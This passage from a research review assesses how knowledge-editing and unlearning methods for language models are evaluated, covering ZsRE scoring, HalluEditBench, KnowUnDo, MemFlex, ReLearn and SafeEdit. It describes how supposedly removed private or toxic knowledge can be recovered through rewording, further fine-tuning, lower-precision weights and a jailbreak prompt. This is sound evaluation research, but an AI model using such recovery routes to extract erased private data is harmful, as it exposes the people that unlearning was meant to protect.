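The 2024 study is harder to classify because Zhang and colleagues describe its answers as freely generated, but later experiments suggest they were not. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed the study's evaluation with Llama 2 7B and got ZsRE scores for FT-M and ROME within a tenth of a percentage point of the study's. The unedited model already scored 37.49% in this set-up.

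A score of that size before any editing is typical of teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 38.6% on ZsRE's unrelated questions with teacher forcing and credit for each correct word, but only 0.2% when every word had to be right. The comparison is indirect because the models and questions differ. The 2024 scores were probably teacher-forced too, but only the code that produced them could confirm this.

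The group quickly updated its EasyEdit software, adding the stricter evaluation in March 2025. Yang and colleagues confirm that EasyEdit now supports both kinds of test. The group also began using a model as judge for CKnowEdit, its question set for editing Chinese-language knowledge.

### A thousand edits under the stricter test

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits, one after another, on questions that all the unedited models had got wrong. The three models edited with FT-M still answered an average of 40.5% correctly. The average for the other methods was about 2.8%. (The paper's text gives 9.3%, but the results in its table average to that only if FT-M is included.) ROME, MEMIT and MEND scored at or very near zero, and WISE ranged from 6.0% to 19.5%.

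FT-M led, but it disrupted most of the model's unrelated answers. Its locality was 20.4% on Mistral 7B, 7.2% on Llama 2 and 0.4% on Llama 3. GRACE had perfect locality but produced only about 2% of the new answers. Yang and colleagues think FT-M holds up because it optimises the current weights at every step, which avoids the outdated calculations that the 2024 study had blamed.

Making edits in batches didn't solve the problem. On Llama 3, MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M did best with one edit at a time, but neither reached 30%.

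These experiments cover only short factual questions and models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small and now old. They leave out methods that put the new fact in the prompt, as well as UltraEdit and RLEdit, the editors that later lasted through 20,000 edits. Yang and colleagues call their work an "existence proof" of problems in evaluation, which seems right. The experiments establish that the old scores were inflated, but not how well the best current editor would do.

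### Correcting mistakes that the model really makes

The unedited model already scores 37.49% on ZsRE. If a model gets credit on a question before the edit, a high score afterwards is weak evidence that editing corrects mistakes. Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench to test whether it does. They took 143,557 facts from Wikidata, covering 26 topics, and dropped those with more than one right answer. They then asked three models about the rest and kept the questions that each model got wrong, between 12,619 and 14,366 per model. They sampled about 2,000 of these for each model, so every model scores zero before editing.

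One of the questions asks for the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. Llama 3 8B's answer was "Pierrepont Hill", which the edit should change to El Cerro del Aripo. FT-M was nearly perfect on the older question sets but corrected only around 60% of such errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's scores dropped similarly.

GRACE came first on this measure but scored near zero in Yang and colleagues' tests, probably because of how the questions were worded. Huang and colleagues ask the corrected question in the same words as the edit, and GRACE's edit takes effect only when the model's internal state matches a stored one. When they reworded the question, or made it multiple-choice or yes-or-no, GRACE did worse than the unedited model. A user who phrases the question differently therefore gets no benefit from the edit and may get a worse answer than before.

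They also tested questions that need up to six steps of reasoning, such as which ocean lies near the capital of the island that contains the country's highest point. Most methods made the model worse at these questions. The unedited model could answer some without knowing the first fact, presumably because it had memorised the final answers. This benchmark does test putting the new fact in the prompt, which helped slightly.

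In the most lifelike part of the benchmark, the tester argues with the edited model. After the model answers, the tester says the answer is wrong and asks whether El Cerro del Aripo is the highest point, yes or no, for up to ten rounds. In Llama 2 7B, every method's score fell sharply. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, scores for ROME and MEMIT stayed steady and fairly high, but with GRACE and the prompting method, the models easily abandoned the edited answer. The correct reply is always "yes", though, so a model that tends to say yes would appear very robust.

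### Negated questions

People also ask about facts in the negative. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, which reported the true-or-false tests on Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, tests this in a second experiment. After the same edit, the model has to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and "English" is now the wrong word. In the reverse test, the model is edited with the statement that her mother tongue is not English and has to complete the positive sentence.

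The paper covers nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, each with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama 3 8B Instruct produced the edited word after MEMIT edits. WikiCounterFact and MQuAKE are two other sets of facts.

| Question set | Positive edit, positive question | Positive edit, negated question | Negated edit, positive question |
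|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |

Only the first column should be high. The paper's explanation is that these methods tie the subject's name to the new word, and the words in between have little effect. That fits how the methods work, since the key comes from the subject's name, which the model reads before "is" or "is not".

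The paper describes this as a complete collapse on all four question sets, which its results contradict. On WikiCounterFact, Llama produced the edited word in only 4% to 8% of the negated questions, whichever method made the edits. The tables have no scores for unedited models, which may also handle negation badly. After 2,000 edits, some errors could come from accumulated damage rather than from how a single edit works. The paper doesn't test FT-M, ROME or WISE.

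The true-or-false results are better evidence because they leave out statements that the model already judged true before the edit. With MEMIT on CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time. The figures for Llama were 98.2% and 64.6%. Many edits therefore carry over to a different kind of question, but far fewer than the usual score suggests.

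### Whether unrelated answers really stay the same

Several of the same researchers then examined locality, which is often tested by comparing the edited model's reply to an unrelated question with the answer in the dataset. Liu and colleagues took 2,000 such questions from ZsRE and used a judge model to check Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers before any editing. Only about 33% agreed with the dataset. Under teacher forcing, however, the model scored 40.6% on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on those where it didn't. Such a test can hardly detect when an edit destroys knowledge, because the score barely depends on whether the model had that knowledge.

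Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. If $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ words that the original model considers most likely to come right after question $q$, and $S_k(q,\theta^*)$ is the same set for the edited model, the score is

$$\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, this is the share of questions for which the most likely next word is still the same. To check the measure, they made 2,000 edits with MEMIT while varying $\lambda$, its setting for protecting old associations. The results on ZsRE, in percent, were:

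| Protection $\lambda$ | Usual locality score | Same most likely word |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 38.5 | 100.0 |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The edited models score slightly better than the original on the usual measure, and weakening the protection makes almost no difference to that score. The new measure shows that the usual setting changes the most likely first word of more than half of the unrelated answers. Some of those changes will be harmless, such as a reply that opens with "The" instead of a name, and the measure covers only the first word. The results show that the model's behaviour has changed, but they don't establish that it has lost knowledge.

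The criticism applies less to the group's 2023 definition of locality, which already compares the edited model with the old one. It applies fully to tests that use the dataset's answers, where accounting for it can change the ranking of methods. AlphaEdit and MEMIT score about the same on CounterFact by the usual measures, but the most likely word stayed the same for 71.2% of questions with AlphaEdit and 76.8% with MEMIT, even though AlphaEdit has the stricter rule. WISE kept the same most likely word for 97.7% of questions, but gave the new answer to only 18.0% of the edited questions. RLEdit kept it for 2.6%, though Liu and colleagues made all 2,000 edits in one batch, and RLEdit is a method for sequential editing.

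## Tests of whether unlearned or toxic content is really gone

Correcting a fact in a model works if users see the right answer, even if the old one remains in the weights. Erasing a home address is different, because a copy left in the weights may still come out in some other way. A test of erasure has to cover more than the reply to one question, which most early tests didn't do.

### Erasing private facts

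One of those early tests is Sanitation, an 80-question privacy experiment by Zhang and colleagues. ROME made the model refuse 85.00% of the time but preserved only 50.31% of its other answers. (The study's text still gives 90% and 55.61%, from before the group fixed bugs in its software.) FT-M scored 75.00% and 47.07%. MEMIT preserved more of the other answers, 67.47%, but made the model refuse less than half the time. The test also can't show whether a model has lost an address or just learned to answer "I don't know."

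Tian and colleagues built a more careful benchmark, KnowUnDo. For the privacy half, they had GPT-4 invent 60 authors. The model should retain each author's name, genre, birth details and awards (the Retention Scope) but unlearn their parents, email and address (the Unlearn Scope). Since the invented authors couldn't have been in any model's training data, Tian's team first fine-tuned their models on these facts and then tried to remove some of them. The copyright half covers 30 popular books. The model should stop rewriting or extending each book's story but still be able to review the book or give its publication date.

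Their method, MemFlex, chooses which parts of the model to change before changing anything. It takes a question from the Unlearn Scope, swaps the right answer for a random one, and computes the gradient, which shows how each weight would have to move to make that random answer more likely. It repeats this five times and averages the results to get $G_U$. The same steps with questions from the Retention Scope give $G_R$. MemFlex then compares the two gradients in each module $i$ of the model and selects the modules where

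$$\cos(G_{U,i},\,G_{R,i})<\mu\qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert G_{U,i}\rVert>\sigma$$

The cosine is 1 when both gradients point the same way, so the first condition excludes modules where removing the address would probably damage the awards too. The second condition excludes modules that have little to do with the address. For LLaMA-2 on the privacy data, $\mu$ was 0.96, which excludes only modules where the gradients are almost parallel. Training then updates only the selected modules, making the unwanted answers less likely and the wanted ones more likely.

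The table shows LLaMA-2's results on the privacy data, in percent. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the model less likely to give the answers it should forget.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.00 | 100.00 | 50.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.56 | 2.50 | 49.53 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on answers to keep | 90.38 | 66.02 | 78.20 |
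| MemFlex | 82.95 | 81.80 | 82.37 |

Gradient ascent removes nearly everything about the authors, so its average is no better than that of a model that has forgotten nothing. This supports Tian's complaint that existing methods are too blunt, as does later work from outside the group. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested NPO, a gentler variant of gradient ascent that limits how far the model can drift. On TOFU, another set of questions about invented authors, the model's general usefulness still fell from 0.76 to 0.11.

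MemFlex leads the best rival in the table by about four points, but it forgets less than that rival. Tian and his co-authors also gave it a learning rate six times higher than the other methods', so tuning may account for some of the lead. When *GRAIL* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reran MemFlex on LLaMA-2, MemFlex scored 94.40% for forgetting private facts and 72.79% for retention. The average of the two scores is close to the original average, but the balance between forgetting and retention is quite different.

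A simple filter also beat MemFlex on the benchmark. This was a small classifier that Tian and colleagues trained to recognise questions in the Unlearn Scope, and it scored 83.63% for forgetting and 96.29% for retention. But when they put an ordinary opening such as "You are a helpful assistant" before each question, its forgetting score fell to 51.25%. MemFlex was more robust to the same change.

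### What counts as forgetting

KnowUnDo counts a fact as forgotten when the model's most probable answer $y$ to the question $x_u$ is no longer the original answer $y_u$:

$$\arg\max_{y}P_{\theta'}(y\mid x_u)\neq y_u$$

A model therefore passes the test if the address has dropped to second place, or if it answers with nonsense. When Tian and his co-authors asked how fans could reach Priya Gupta, one of the invented authors, the original model gave her street address and the MemFlex model wrote "her" over and over. This reply protects the address, but nobody would want a chatbot to answer like that, and it might suggest that something was removed.

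The invented facts may also be unusually easy to remove. The models learned them in a short round of fine-tuning through small added matrices, whereas a real address would have entered during the original training, perhaps from many web pages. Tian and colleagues saw a hint of this difference in their copyright tests. The models had already learned something about the books in their original training, and unlearning that changed only the added matrices left them more confused than it did in the privacy tests. Using real private data would have been hard to justify, but without it KnowUnDo doesn't test the kind of knowledge people most want removed. The benchmark also scores only the model's answers, so it can't support the 2024 study's claim that nobody can circumvent changes to the weights.

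ZJUNLP's next method, ReLearn, deals with the nonsense. In *ReLearn*, which Tian did not co-author, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute this to what they call a probability seesaw. Reducing the probability of one word raises the probability of others, and the next most likely word may be just as sensitive. If training keeps reducing the probability of whichever word is most likely, the probability ends up spread over random words.

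ReLearn instead trains the model on replacement answers. Another language model rewrites each question in several ways and supplies a relevant but vague answer, for instance that fans can get in touch "through conventional electronic communication channels". A checking step rejects replacements that reveal anything private. The training data also includes questions the model should still answer and general questions.

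Xu and colleagues also replaced the usual scores. Their Knowledge Forgetting Rate looks for the key names and details of the original answer, and uses a second model to check whether the new answer contradicts the old one:

$$\mathrm{KFR}=\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\mathbf 1\big[E_i<0.3\ \text{ or the new answer contradicts the old}\big]$$

$E_i$ is the share of key details that still appear in answer $i$, and $D$ is the number of questions. An answer counts towards the matching Knowledge Retention Rate only if it contains more than 30% of the key details and no contradiction. A separate linguistic score, partly borrowed from research on the speech of Alzheimer's patients, penalises poor vocabulary and repetition.

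On KnowUnDo's privacy questions, ReLearn scored 0.88 for forgetting and 0.74 for retention, while the best version of NPO scored 0.99 and 0.45. GPT-4o rated the fluency of ReLearn's answers to the questions it should have forgotten at 4.94 out of 5, compared with 1.12 for NPO. A method can still get a high forgetting score by producing nonsense, and this problem shows up only in the other measures. Versions of gradient ascent got a perfect 1.00 for forgetting. Xu and colleagues mention MemFlex but don't compare ReLearn with it, so the group never showed which of its two methods works better.

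*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, October 2026), an outside test of ReLearn, broadly confirmed its results on KnowUnDo, measuring 0.82 for both forgetting and retention. On TOFU, however, ReLearn's answers were full of filler such as "the individual in question". On questions the model should still answer, human raters gave its answers only 1.97 out of 3 for relevance. Cong and colleagues' own method, which deletes only the sensitive facts from an answer and trains the model to prefer what remains, scored 0.92 for forgetting and 0.88 for retention on KnowUnDo. Although they were promoting this rival method, the vagueness they reported is a believable side effect of ReLearn, because it trains the model to be vague on purpose.

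Other work confirms that the older scores are not enough. *BLADE* (2026), another unlearning method, reduced the recall of KnowUnDo's private content by 81% while keeping 87% of the quality of the answers it should retain. However, an AI judge found that some answers still leaked the meaning of private content, which word-overlap scores had missed. The group had already acknowledged the problem in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), its entry in a competition on removing sensitive content. The entry merged two unlearned models with complementary faults and came second out of 26 teams, but the group wrote that neither word overlap nor tests that estimate whether a text was in the training data are enough to establish successful unlearning.

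### Whether removed knowledge comes back

A more direct test of erasure is to change something after unlearning and see whether the knowledge returns. The mildest change is to reword the question. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 13 methods this way, though not MemFlex. On TOFU, they could also compare each unlearned model with the ideal result of unlearning, a model that had never trained on the authors to be forgotten.

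The table gives some of their results for LLaMA2-7B after unlearning 5% of the authors. Word overlap is measured between the model's answer and the original answer. Probability is the average probability the model assigns to each word of the original answer, given the words before it. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Model | Word overlap, original question | Probability, original question | Probability, reworded question |
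|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on these authors | 39.56 | 14.61 | 12.29 |
| Gradient ascent | 73.24 | 83.41 | 60.21 |
| Trained to say it doesn't know | 36.59 | 87.10 | 65.40 |
| PerMU, their own method | 33.66 | 39.23 | 30.14 |

The third row, which shows the version also trained on answers to keep, is the most worrying. This model's written answers show as little knowledge of the authors as those of a model never trained on data about them, but it still assigns the original answers nearly six times the probability that the other model does. Refusals like those in the Sanitation test could easily hide knowledge in the same way.

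Wang and colleagues conclude that current methods erase only the exact wording of a fact and leave paraphrases intact. Their TOFU figures suggest instead that gradient ascent hardly removed the facts in the first place, probably because the testers adjusted each method's learning rate to keep the models similarly useful. Gradient ascent did worse on the original questions than on the reworded ones, so rewording didn't bring back forgotten facts. When the task was to unlearn only 1% of the authors, it came closer to the ideal on reworded questions, at 29.07% against 15.48%.

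They also asked related questions about real people. For example, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is shouldn't be able to give that son's birthday. The methods did badly on such questions. Inside a model unlearned with gradient ascent, the first word of the right answer rose rapidly through the rankings in the middle layers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (August 2026) found a similar weakness. Direct questions could recover removed facts, and for five methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, questions that needed several steps of reasoning usually recovered even more.

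Further training is a harsher test. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and found that the models also recovered other removed facts, which could not be inferred from the first set. This is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still in the weights.

Unlearned content can even return by accident. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned a set of news articles but had also become worse at answering questions in general. Its developers fine-tuned it on ordinary instruction data to restore that ability, and its score for knowledge of the removed articles rose from 40.2 to 58.1. General improvement doesn't explain most of this change, because the model's score on the articles it was meant to keep rose only from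 51.6 to 53.8. Developers routinely continue training a model after changing it, so they could undo unlearning without noticing.

Newer unlearning methods may be better at keeping removed knowledge from returning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge removed with JensUn++ did not return after further training on harmless data. This is the best evidence so far that such a return isn't inevitable, though training on harmless data is a weaker test than training on some of the removed facts.

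Unlearned knowledge can also return without any training. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. If unlearning has moved a weight only slightly, rounding can undo the change. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that lower precision could restore supposedly unlearned content. Xu and colleagues then switched models from one 16-bit format to another that keeps fewer digits. The forgetting rate fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, while ReLearn's rose by 1.4%. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that the effect of lower precision depends on the method and the benchmark. Removal of specific content was less stable than removal of hazardous knowledge, which is a problem for privacy because personal details such as home addresses are specific content.

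Xu and colleagues also reported that ReLearn's forgetting rate improved by 6.9% under a well-known jailbreak prompt. Cong and colleagues, who used TOFU rather than KnowUnDo, found that the same prompt weakened ReLearn. Its robustness may therefore depend on the content being unlearned.

None of these recovery results comes from MemFlex. *LACUNA* (2026) tests how precisely unlearning methods, including MemFlex, locate personal data in a model, and *K-Bench* (2026) includes MemFlex in a benchmark for models that work as agents, but neither provides evidence here that its erasures last. MemFlex could resist recovery better than plain gradient ascent because it concentrates larger changes in fewer modules, but it could do worse if copies of a fact survive in the modules it leaves alone.

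*Editing as Unlearning* (2025), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, compared editing methods with dedicated unlearning methods. It used editing for unlearning by replacing the model's original answers with refusals. WISE and AlphaEdit did well, especially on knowledge from a model's original training, so the case for using editing to stop a model from revealing facts is stronger than the Sanitation scores suggested. But WISE keeps the original weights, so a method can do well on tests of a model's answers without erasing anything.

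### Changing toxic behaviour

Toxicity is harder to define than an address because the same word can be harmful in one sentence and harmless in another, which is why the 2024 study raises concerns about methods that only suppress toxic words. The study also tested editing on ConvSent, where the goal is to change the sentiment a model expresses about one topic, such as bananas, without changing how it talks about others. SERAC scored highest, at 62.75%, and ROME scored 45.79%, although both scored above 96% on the factual questions in ZsRE. Good scores on facts are therefore weak evidence that editing can remove a harmful attitude.

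Mengru Wang and colleagues at ZJUNLP presented a benchmark called SafeEdit in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024). Tian is not among the paper's ten authors. SafeEdit covers nine kinds of unsafe content and tests whether a model stays safe when people phrase harmful requests to get past its safeguards. It also checks whether the model can still do ordinary tasks.

Their method, DINM, compares the model's internal states while it processes a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request. It picks the layer where those states differ most and trains that layer to make the safe answer more likely. The paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning may only suppress the activity of toxic parameters, whereas DINM reduces their toxicity "to a certain extent". Even this modest claim is difficult to establish, because the chosen layer may only be where the model distinguishes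 safe from unsafe answers, and other layers could still produce the harmful text.

The group's later software, *EasyEdit2* (2025), takes a different approach. It steers a model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes, and can change properties such as safety, sentiment and personality without altering the weights. Steering is easy to adjust and switch off, which is useful for a developer who wants to control a model's tone, but anyone who has the model's files can also switch it off.
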